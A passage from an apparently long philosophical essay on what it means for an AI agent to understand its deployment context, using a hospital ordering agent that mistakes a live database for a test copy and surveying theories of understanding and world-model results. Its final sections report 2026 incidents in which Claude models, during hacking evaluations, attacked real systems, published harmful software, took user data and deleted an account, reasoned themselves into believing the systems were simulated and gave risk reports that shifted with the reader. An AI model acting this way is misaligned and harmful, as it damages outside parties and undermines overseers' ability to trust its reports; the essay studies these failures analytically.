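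Riggs's belief may also do little damage to his understanding because it is nearly right. His wife did have a frightening experience in the water as a small child, and that explains most of what he attributes to the accident.

Kvanvig accepts that his distinctions are vague, including where the periphery ends, and cites Aristotle's advice not to look for more precision than a subject allows. For example, it is unclear whether the address of the supplier's head office is a peripheral part of the hospital agent's deployment context or no part of it. This hardly matters while the agent only places orders, but if it also had to post recalled vials back to the head office, the address would clearly be part of its situation.

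### What depends on a commitment

One natural suggestion is that central commitments are the ones with the most explanatory importance. Since a false commitment explains nothing about the actual hospital, we have to judge its importance by how much the missed truth explains. The fact that the database is live explains why vans arrive, bills follow, and a duplicate order fills a storeroom, while the supplier's current address explains almost nothing that happens on the wards.

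Gordon is more definite, holding that a belief is central to someone's understanding of a subject if being wrong about it would make them significantly less reliable at making predictions or working with information about that subject. Someone who thinks socialist realism began in Russia in 1931, when it began in 1932, can still reason well about modern Russian history.

She suggests that, other things being equal, a belief has more influence of this kind when more of a person's other beliefs directly depend on it. Suppose your relative Abel has spent years in prison for a series of murders. He pleaded guilty, and everyone believed him. If you learn that he is innocent, you will also have to revise many beliefs about his character, motives and past behaviour. This suggests a simple test, which is to correct one commitment and count how many others change. Correcting the old address changes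 very few, but correcting the test-copy agent's commitment about the database changes what it expects from every order it has sent.

Simple counting is difficult because there is no obvious unit to count. The claim that deliveries take two days supports a separate arrival date for each order, so if each date counts, the claim could be as central as the claim that the database is a copy. Gordon's appeal to reliability helps distinguish the two. The arrival dates are wrong by a day or two at most, which usually doesn't matter. The agent that believes the database is a test copy expects no delivery, but one always comes. The size of the changes therefore matters as well as their number.

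Gordon points out that non-factivists can use the same idea. Elgin thinks that understanding involves knowing how to draw the inferences and perform the actions that it licenses. This can't mean all of them, since a chemist with a mental block about one obscure element still understands chemistry. But some abilities are central because many others depend on them, and a chemist who couldn't carry out basic reactions, such as combining hydrogen and nitrogen to make ammonia, plausibly wouldn't understand chemistry.

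### Degrees and thresholds

Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, explains degrees of understanding without drawing a line between centre and periphery. He holds that someone has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if they know everything about it and their knowledge is as well connected as possible, meaning that their beliefs are based on one another in ways that reflect what explains and supports what. Everyone else understands it to the degree that they approach this ideal.

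Kelp adds a threshold for saying without qualification that someone understands. The person must be close enough to full knowledge that they would probably succeed at any task the context calls for, given the necessary skills and suitable conditions. Primary school teachers discussing exam results might therefore say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would not say this of the same child.

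Kelp measures understanding by closeness to full knowledge, so a single error need not eliminate it. This also fits the case of Copernicus, who came closer to full knowledge than his predecessors but remained some way from it. The account's weakness is that Kelp, as he admits, has no detailed account of closeness. Counting known facts is not enough, because understanding can be deep as well as broad.

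Kelp's one precise principle covers only special cases. Under it, one person understands a phenomenon better than another if she shares all the other's beliefs about it, all the other's relevant knowledge and all the connections within that knowledge, and knows something more. The principle can't rank the three hospital agents, because each has a false commitment that the others lack. Nor can it rank the test-copy agent below a corrected version of itself, because the corrected version doesn't share the false belief. Kelp would presumably still say that the database error puts the agent much further from full knowledge than the address error. But to justify this he would need some measure of importance, such as the number and size of the changes a correction would bring.

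### Adequacy for a purpose

Freeborn allows a model to misrepresent its target and still support understanding. An agent system S understands a property p of a target system T to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Some subsystem M of S works as an adequate model of an aspect of T.
2. M tracks p systematically and has not just memorized it.
3. Appropriate bridge principles connect the terms of M with those of T.
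4. S can use M to derive certain properties of p, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purposes the agent will use the model for, an idea Freeborn takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker. Such a model may idealize or distort the target, but it must at least allow sufficiently accurate predictions of p, and must do so because it represents and tracks at least some features of the target.

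Since these conditions apply to one property at a time, the same error can ruin an agent's understanding of one property without affecting its understanding of another. The test-copy agent can meet all four conditions for the rate at which a ward uses insulin, but its model is always wrong about whether an order will bring a delivery, so it falls short of the minimum for that property. Likewise, the two-day figure is adequate for planning glove supplies but not for a ward that is short of insulin.

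Freeborn also proposes checking the second condition by changing features of the situation that make no difference to p and seeing whether the system's predictions stay roughly the same. In the hospital, a tester could remove the word "test" from the live database's name. If the agent then began to treat the database as live, its earlier commitment had depended on the name rather than on where the orders go. An agent that correctly treated a database as live only because of its name would also fail this check.

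The account does not specify which properties matter, because that depends on the purpose. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital needs an adequate model of what its orders do, but one that only forecasts demand may not need such a model.

### An illustration: the cost of an error

Once the purpose is fixed, we can try to put a number on an error. The following test is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Define the cost of a false commitment as

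cost = loss from acting on the commitment − loss from acting on the truth

The subtraction is necessary because some losses would occur anyway. If a vial would have expired under any sensible plan, the false commitment did not cause the loss.

Suppose each of the three agents places 1,000 orders. The old address changes none of them. Because of the two-day figure, 30 orders go out too late, and the hospital pays a courier 50 euros for each. The test-copy agent believes it is in a realistic rehearsal, so it handles ordinary orders sensibly. But it also sends four large orders to see how the system responds, and the hospital spends 20,000 euros on each for medicines it can't use.

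| False claim the agent acts on | Orders it changes | Cost per changed order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is at its old address | 0 | none | 0 euros |
| Every delivery takes two days | 30 | 50 euros | 1,500 euros |
| The database is a test copy | 4 | 20,000 euros | 80,000 euros |

The totals match most people's judgements about the three agents, but the number of changed orders does not, because by that measure the two-day figure is the worst of the three.

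A false commitment can also help. Rancourt's physics student predicts orbits better with Newton's false theory than she could with Einstein's equations. Similarly, the hospital would save money by letting the agent use the two-day figure if working with the full range of delivery times slowed the agent so much that more orders went out late.

An error may do little harm just by luck. Suppose the test-copy agent sends trial orders at random, at an average rate of four in every 1,000. A trial period of 250 orders has about a 37% chance of including none, in which case the error would appear harmless. Gordon considers a related problem, in which someone uses higher mathematics only to analyse football statistics. That person's unusual interests should not decide which beliefs are central to understanding higher mathematics. She proposes asking how reliable the person would be across a suitably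 wide range of predictions, including ones they never make. For the hospital agent, this means estimating the harm across all the orders it might reasonably have to place, including those in an emergency or a shortage.

### Whether the stakes should matter

Someone could object that this test makes understanding depend on the stakes and not only on the mind. Suppose the supplier agrees to take back unwanted medicines for a full refund. The four trial orders now cost almost nothing, so under the test the error about the database is no more serious than the one about the address. The test then implies that the refund policy improved the agent's understanding of its situation, which is strange because the agent's world model has not changed.

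Understanding requires a connection to the facts as well as the right state of mind, as the case of the drugged person with a coherent story about the hospital showed. If someone secretly replaced the live database with a real test copy, the agent that believes it is working on a test copy would become right without changing at all. But this answers only part of the objection, because a refund policy changes neither the agent nor the truth of its commitment.

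Contextualists have a reply to the rest. They hold that the standard an agent must meet for a speaker to say correctly that "the agent understands its situation" depends partly on the stakes. In *The Epistemology of Understanding*, Bachmann requires the agent to know some of the relevant facts, to know some of the ways they depend on one another, and to be able to use this knowledge to solve every problem the speaker considers relevant. The teachers and the hiring committee, for example, apply different standards to the same eight-year-old.

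An analyst who wants to know only how quickly the hospital will use up its insulin can truly say that the agent understands the hospital's supplies. The pharmacist, who also needs to know what will happen if an order goes out twice, can truly deny that it does. A generous refund policy might make the pharmacist care less about duplicate orders, which would lower her standard for understanding without improving the agent.

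Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, gives interests a larger role and drops the requirement of truth. On this account, understanding is the ability to use a representation to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. When your computer breaks down, you might say that Ned, a technician, understands computers better than Ted, a software developer. The next day, when your company needs an app, you might say that nobody understands computers better than Ted. People do talk this way, but if usefulness is all that matters, the refund policy seems to improve the test-copy agent's understanding of ordering, which is the result presented as absurd in the objection. Bachmann's account can avoid this result because it still requires the agent to know relevant facts, whatever the speaker's interests.

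Philosophers also disagree about what a higher standard does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter argues that in more demanding contexts we should attribute less understanding rather than none. A history student in a room full of experts, for example, still understands some history. This is sensible, but the pharmacist still needs a threshold to decide whether the agent understands enough to place orders.

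The most plausible answer is probably to separate how well an agent understands its situation from how much understanding is enough, as Kelp does. The first depends on the agent's commitments and the facts, and the second depends on the stakes. Under the refund policy, the test-copy agent is exactly as wrong as before, but its error does the hospital less harm. On this view, the cost test helps to set the threshold for enough understanding but doesn't measure how well the agent understands.

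### Real effects and authorization

The accounts disagree about many commitments, but they mostly agree that whether an agent's actions have real effects is a central one. Whether the effects are real explains most of what follows from an order, and correcting an error about this changes the agent's expectations about everything it does. By Kelp's standard, the test-copy agent is too far from full knowledge to manage the hospital's orders reliably, however skilful it is, and by Freeborn's standard it has no adequate model of what an order does.

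The potential harm is also unusually large, because this commitment affects how careful the agent is about everything else. An agent that miscounts the vials in a cupboard still has a reason to check a large order before sending it, but an agent that thinks its orders reach nobody has much less reason to check any of them. Nothing in the test-copy agent's world model would have stopped it from sending forty trial orders instead of four. Claude models showed a similar lack of care when they attacked real systems during what they took to be simulations.

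Commitments about what is authorized are similar. Suppose the hospital agent falsely believes that it may order morphine without the pharmacist's approval. Correcting this belief would change which orders it sends, whom it asks, and what it does about morphine already on its way. The mistake could be serious even if the wards needed every vial, since the hospital might have broken the rules on controlled drugs.

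Authorization matters because a deployment context includes people and what they permit, as well as the stock. An agent that is wrong about its authorization could still forecast morphine use perfectly, but it would need the approval rule to explain why the pharmacist cancels an order or suspends its access. What an agent may do also often depends on whether its actions are real. A hospital might well allow trial orders on a test copy, so an agent that mistakes the live database for a copy is likely to be wrong about its permissions too.

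However, if an agent can only read stock levels and write forecasts, it matters much less whether it takes the database to be live. The accounts also give different results for an agent that behaves exactly the same in a rehearsal as in real work. If it took the live database for a copy, it would wrongly predict that none of its orders would arrive, so the error would be central by Gordon's definition. But it would send the same orders as an agent that knew the truth, so the error would not harm the hospital.

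## How understanding is related to reliable action

An agent that behaves the same in a rehearsal as in real work can act well without understanding what its actions do. The hospital cares most about how far it can count on this behavior.

Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) considers a simpler version of the problem. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road it is. Both will arrive, and both can lead others there. Meno suggests that the man who knows will always find the way, while the other will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always right will always be right, and Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more than right opinion.

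Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless somebody tied them down. True opinions are as useful as knowledge while they stay, but they don't stay until one "makes them fast with causal reasoning". If a stranger on the road insists that Larissa lies the other way, a traveler with only a true opinion may well turn back, while one who knows why the road leads there has a reason to keep walking.

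Two hospital agents could differ in the same way. Both correctly treat the ordering database as live, one because the database's name includes the word "live" and the other because it has seen vans arrive after it placed orders. They would act alike until the hospital dropped "live" from the name, when only the second agent would still have its reason for treating the database as live.

Plato's two travellers are both right about the road to Larissa. But a traveller with a false opinion can also get there, for example if he takes the correct road because he wrongly thinks it is the only one out of town.

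### Success semantics

Some philosophers have tried to define truth by its connection with successful action. In 1927 Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. He suggested that we can call this behavior a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the belief is true if avoiding them is useful. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name "success semantics". On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever condition guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires that motivate them.

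We can identify what an agent assumes by working out what must be true for its plan to succeed. This method suits AI systems because it requires neither words nor consciousness. The test-copy agent sends large trial orders to learn about the system without harming anyone. That plan works only if the orders have no effect, so the agent falsely assumes that they have none.

However, a single success doesn't show that the commitments behind it are true, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a ward uses 30 vials of insulin a day and deliveries take three days, so the agent should reorder when 90 vials are left. If the agent thinks the ward uses 45 vials a day and deliveries take two days, it also arrives at 90, and every order goes out at the right time. If it corrected only its estimate of daily use, it would reorder at 60 vials, and the ward would have no insulin for a day.

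Other errors succeed because they never matter, like the old address of the supplier's head office.

Whyte can answer that a true belief must bring success whatever the agent wants, as long as the other beliefs it acts on are true. The figure of 45 vials fails this test because it leads to overstocking once the agent has the right delivery time, and to a false report if the pharmacist asks how much insulin the ward uses. The old address fails if the agent wants to post something there. This answer uses the truth of some beliefs to define the truth of others, so the definition has to cover all of them together. Robert Brandom also objected that true beliefs don't guarantee success, because an agent may be ignorant of an obstacle. A closed motorway can delay the insulin even if all the agent's beliefs are true.

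Even if success semantics fails as a theory of truth, it suggests that an agent's success with many different aims, in many different circumstances, is much stronger evidence against false commitments than a long series of similar successes. An agent could keep succeeding in similar ways despite having many false commitments.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers who explain understanding by abilities also ask for success across a range of cases. Alison Hills lists six abilities that come with understanding why something is so. Suppose a van brought insulin because the agent had sent an order through the live database. Someone who understands why the van came can:

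1. follow another person's explanation of why it came;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer from the order that a van would come;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as an order for gloves;
5. identify the order as the reason, given that the van came;
6. find the reason in a similar case, such as a delivery of gloves.

The agent that wrongly believes it is working in a test copy of the database has some of these abilities. It can still say what would be delivered if it placed an order through a live database, whether for insulin or gloves. But when a van delivers one of its orders, it looks for someone who telephoned the supplier. An examiner who states the facts of the situation in the question will therefore miss the agent's mistake, while one who asks it to explain a real event has a good chance of finding it. The agent may also explain fluently why its orders have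 no effect, but this explanation isn't understanding, because the orders do have an effect.

According to a related test from James Woodward, an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, such as how much insulin the ward would have needed with ten fewer patients. On Grimm's view, understanding must meet the same test, because grasping a structure means anticipating the effects of changes. Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways to make effective inferences about the thing or to manipulate it. On his account, what counts as effective depends on the context.

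Kelp objects to Wilkenfeld by imagining a being that knows everything but is completely passive. It draws no inferences and manipulates no representations, yet it seems to understand everything. One could reply that the being is able to do these things but doesn't. If Kelp insists that it lacks even the ability, it is less clear that the being understands, because it starts to resemble an encyclopedia. The objection is stronger against views that require understanding to show in outward action.

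A false model can pass all these tests within limits. Zagzebski's example is the belief that objects falling in a vacuum near the earth gain 32 feet per second of speed every second. This is not strictly true, because it ignores the pull of everything except the earth, but someone who holds it can correctly answer most questions about what would have happened under different conditions. For instance, an object that falls for three seconds instead of two reaches 96 feet per second instead of 64. The belief fails for an object dropped from 4,000 miles up, where gravity is only about a quarter as strong. How much a person's correct answers show about their model therefore depends on the range of conditions the questions cover.

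### What adaptable agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it acts. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. An agent adapts well if its regret, the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best possible, is small after each shift.

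The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the decision was. Forecasting and diagnosis usually meet this condition.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The agent adapts to every shift that fixes or alters individual variables, and to random mixtures of such shifts.
- The agent knows which shift has happened.

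The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where changing a variable happens not to affect the expected outcome.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Here is a hospital version with invented figures. The agent decides whether to order extra insulin. The order gains 3 points if demand surges and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak of flu leads to a surge. A tester announces that there is an outbreak with probability *q*, and that otherwise the hospital has arranged matters so that demand cannot surge. The expected gain from ordering is

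q × [3p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

so the best policy is to start ordering when *q* passes 1/(4*p*). If a perfect agent starts ordering at *q* = 50%, the tester can infer that *p* is 50%. The tester can then find the probability of a surge when there is no outbreak, using a suitable second mixture. If the two probabilities differ, outbreaks affect demand.

If the agent wrongly thinks that *p* is 80%, it starts ordering when *q* reaches about 31%. This false belief does no harm in most of the tester's mixtures, but the agent loses points on average whenever *q* is between 31% and 50%. The largest expected loss is 0.375 points, so a tester who tolerates a regret of 0.4 will not catch the error. This is why an agent with some regret need only have an approximate model. Richens and Everitt show that the possible error in the model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

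Many agents do change their environment, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for them. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, whose rules don't change and whose state the agent can fully observe. They also assume that the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. One can then work out an estimate *P̂* just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

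|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose it must place 100 orders with one supplier, and can aim for either at most *r* or more than *r* of them to arrive on time. If each order has a 90% chance of arriving on time, a perfect agent will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is low and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches about 90, so an observer can estimate the probability from where the agent switches.

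If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps, the estimate of a 90% probability can be wrong by at most about 3 percentage points. But if an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the error can be more than three times that chance, so the agent might have learned nothing about the accident. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no world model.

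Their experiment suggests that the conclusion can hold even when some assumptions aren't met. Their agent failed completely at some goals in a simulated environment with 20 states, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension to partly observed environments matters for the hospital agent because it never sees the supplier's warehouse.

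These results imply that an agent that is badly wrong about a mechanism that matters, such as how orders lead to deliveries or how patients use insulin, will do badly under some changes or goals. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean having learned a causal model. That is a fairly thin sense of understanding. Richens and colleagues say that their own theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses its model, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

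The theorem implies much less about an agent's knowledge of particular facts. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To assess them well, she needs to know both how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms and that they have had it. The theorem assumes she knows the second fact. If she thinks they haven't been treated, she will misjudge them even if her causal knowledge is perfect. Similarly, the test-copy agent may have excellent causal models of both live databases and test copies, but apply the wrong one. Without information about which database it was using, it would have to infer this from the evidence, and the theorem does not show that it could.

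Passing many tests also doesn't show that either theorem applies to an agent. The tests would have to cover the changes or goals that the proofs require, and few practical tests come close to that.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed how much a small change can affect an agent's performance. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, without a map. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another from random routes.

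Both networks chose legal turns almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the one trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional slips didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

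They then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, a random legal turn had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa described the 1% case as closing 1% of the streets. The test was harder than that suggests, because every turn carried a 1% chance of a detour. The shortest routes used in training averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of rides of that length would include at least one detour. The network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%, which is about what one would expect if nearly all of those rides failed.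 The network seems to have been reliable only when it could follow the routes it chose.

Later networks have done better. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary network produced valid routes 85% of the time, and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state did so 95% of the time. The set-up differs from the original, so the comparison with 74% is only rough. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another training method made networks trained on shortest routes more robust to detours. All of these networks learned only taxi routes, so their scores are a poor guide to how a large language model would perform.

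Despite the impossible streets, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a very accurate map inside the original network trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the network usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were there.

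The network made errors because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Its internal signals for different intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position becomes weak late in a long ride when the destination is still far off. The signal for another intersection can then be stronger, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

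Many of these slips are harmless because the network represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. It tends to confuse an intersection with others that allow the same turns, so its next turn is still legal, and its record of recent positions helps it recover. The network succeeds despite a false commitment about a particular fact because the error rarely matters.

In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with the same accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, and they found little trace of how the streets connect. So the two networks were equally reliable without detours, but this one had a poor map, while the other had a good map and was occasionally wrong about its own position on it. The better map came from more varied training, which is consistent with the theorems but doesn't test them. The test-copy agent resembles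 the network with the good map.

### When rare cases become common

The detour results show how much an agent's success rate depends on the cases it meets. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time except where a certain false commitment matters, and always fails there. If *f* is the share of cases in which the commitment matters, then

success rate = 0.99 × (1 − f)

If these cases make up 1% of the test, the agent succeeds in about 98% of it. If they make up 20% of deployment cases, its success rate falls to about 79%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

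The test gives little warning of this. An agent without the false commitment would score 99%, and in a test of 200 cases the difference between 99% and 98% is two extra failures, which could easily be bad luck. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of the 98%, but the tester couldn't predict the 79% from it without also knowing how the cases in deployment would differ. Finding the cases where the agent fails and reporting them separately would help more, because a hospital could then weight the 99% and the 0% by how often it expects each kind of case.

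Finding them requires some idea of which false commitments the agent might have. Ordinary testing is particularly unhelpful for the test-copy agent. If its developers test it on a copy of the database, its commitment that the database is a copy is true in every test case, and becomes false when the hospital connects the agent to the live database.

### Acting well without understanding, and the reverse

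A system can act reliably without understanding if its environment gives it few chances to make a mistake. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because a column closes only when it is full. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, is also reliable if users ask only about the times it contains.

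Near the end of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares successful statesmen to soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing what they are talking about. He calls such men divine because, "having no understanding", they still succeed in great things. He also thinks their lack of knowledge explains why statesmen such as Themistocles could not make others like themselves. A hospital agent's success could be similarly hard to reproduce. If it depends on some lucky feature of one hospital, such as a supplier that always delivers on time, another hospital that installs the agent may get much worse results.

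Understanding doesn't guarantee good action either, because an agent can have a good model and apply it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large network trained on random walks with a smaller one whose internal map was about equally good. The smaller network was better at keeping track of its location, so it completed 96.7% of its rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the large one, and coped better with detours.

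Good action also depends on what an agent is trying to do. An agent that knows the database is live may still order too little insulin if its instructions reward it only for cutting costs. An agent may also notice signs that it is doing harm and carry on, as some Claude models did during their supposed simulations. Better understanding can make bad action more effective. An employee who steals morphine through the ordering system has to understand it at least as well as her honest colleagues, because she needs to know which orders somebody will check.

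## AI models that took real systems for a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models made mistakes much like the test-copy agent's while acting on real companies' systems. Anthropic was measuring the models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The practice networks were simulated, but the outside firm Irregular had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration in them left the models connected to the real internet.

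Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. None of the prompts limited where the models could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to released versions.

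The incidents allow a better test of a model's commitments than the hospital example does, because researchers could go back to a recorded run, change what the model had seen, and let it continue from there.

### Three different mistakes

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It spent most of its run trying to publish harmful software in a public repository. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the software. The model then used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the genuine authorities vouching for the websites and partly because the date was in 2026. When security scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the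 exercise. It never systematically tested whether the systems were real.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet it had reached was real. It had got there while looking for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on experiments and deliberation. Some results, such as a genuine security certificate, pointed to the real internet, but others, such as implausibly fast replies, seemed to point away from it. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It assumed nearby machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

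Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked a company's website after writing that the site was real. It had failed to find the flag in its practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When researchers later paused the recorded run and questioned Opus 4.7, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers.

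The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command to end the task did not work. It tried to end the task seven more times and also entered an outsider's machine. It never described its surroundings as simulated, though it nearly always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth.

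### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything within reach was part of the exercise. It therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own dispositions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the two main alignment failures but left open how much the models had known. In September the company withdrew the July explanation, which had relied on the models' chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a task.

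Researchers tested how Mythos 5 interpreted its evidence by showing separate instances of the model each output it had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described its evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. It had treated the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question of whether it was real in the other 27%.

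This comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could continue its work without addressing it. The separate instances also lacked the context of the exercise, and a model with good reason to expect a convincing simulation should treat a realistic web page as weaker evidence that the system is real. Still, the result shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the signs.

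Mythos 5's answers to questions are harder to defend. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share had dropped to about 15% by the 250th of its 1,881 actions and was close to zero when it published the software, even though the model had received more evidence in the meantime that the systems were real. The share later rose to about 40% after the model's earlier work was condensed into a summary, so the answers also depended on how its context presented that work.

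In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target. Researchers also looked at cases where the model had admitted some risk and was then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of them it said there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time in a note that researchers described as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Someone honestly reporting a settled belief would have no reason to change the report for a different reader.

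The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it acted outside the practice network in about 45%, the same share as before. In another set of replays, the researchers added one line telling the model outright that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet. It then abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

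These replays are limited because they covered only a few steps, began with the model's earlier reasoning already in place, and relied on language models to classify the results. A model may continue a plan partly because the preceding text is already full of that plan, and there is some evidence for this. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. If it took three more steps between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40%.

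In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop attacking as a hopeful sign, but the model also looked less reassuring in September. In replays of up to ten actions, starting from the point where it had recognized that the company was real, it stopped attacking only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but its original decision to stop may well have been lucky.

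Anthropic has also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on research at the company is separate from this investigation. For now, almost all the evidence on these four incidents comes from Anthropic. However, the company revised its account to one less favorable to itself, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check it.

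### How a coherent hypothesis absorbs evidence

A model can interpret every observation sensibly and still keep thinking that it is in a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts by assigning a probability of 80% to an ordinary simulation with the usual gaps and shortcuts, 15% to a perfect replica of the internet, and 5% to the real internet.

It then makes five independent observations, such as a genuine certificate or a website that behaves exactly as it should. Each has a probability of 0.1 in an ordinary simulation and 0.9 in a perfect replica or on the real internet. By Bayes's theorem, the model should multiply each starting probability by the probability of the observations:

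- ordinary simulation: 0.80 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000008
- perfect replica: 0.15 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0886
- real internet: 0.05 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0295

Dividing each result by their sum gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the intermediate steps.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After one observation | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 80% | 31% | 5% | about 0% |
| Perfect replica | 15% | 52% | 71% | 75% |
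| Real internet | 5% | 17% | 24% | 25% |

The evidence has refuted the model's initial hypothesis, but the model can still truthfully report that it is probably in a simulation. More evidence of the same kind will hardly change this, because such evidence is equally likely in a perfect replica of the internet and on the real one. The replica therefore remains three times as probable as the real internet, even after a thousand observations.

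An observation that even a good replica would probably not produce would be better evidence. If its probability were 0.9 on the real internet and 0.1 in the replica, seeing it once would raise the probability that the internet is real from 25% to 75%. So a model in this position should look for something that would differ between the real internet and a replica, or ask the people running the exercise, instead of collecting more details that look realistic.

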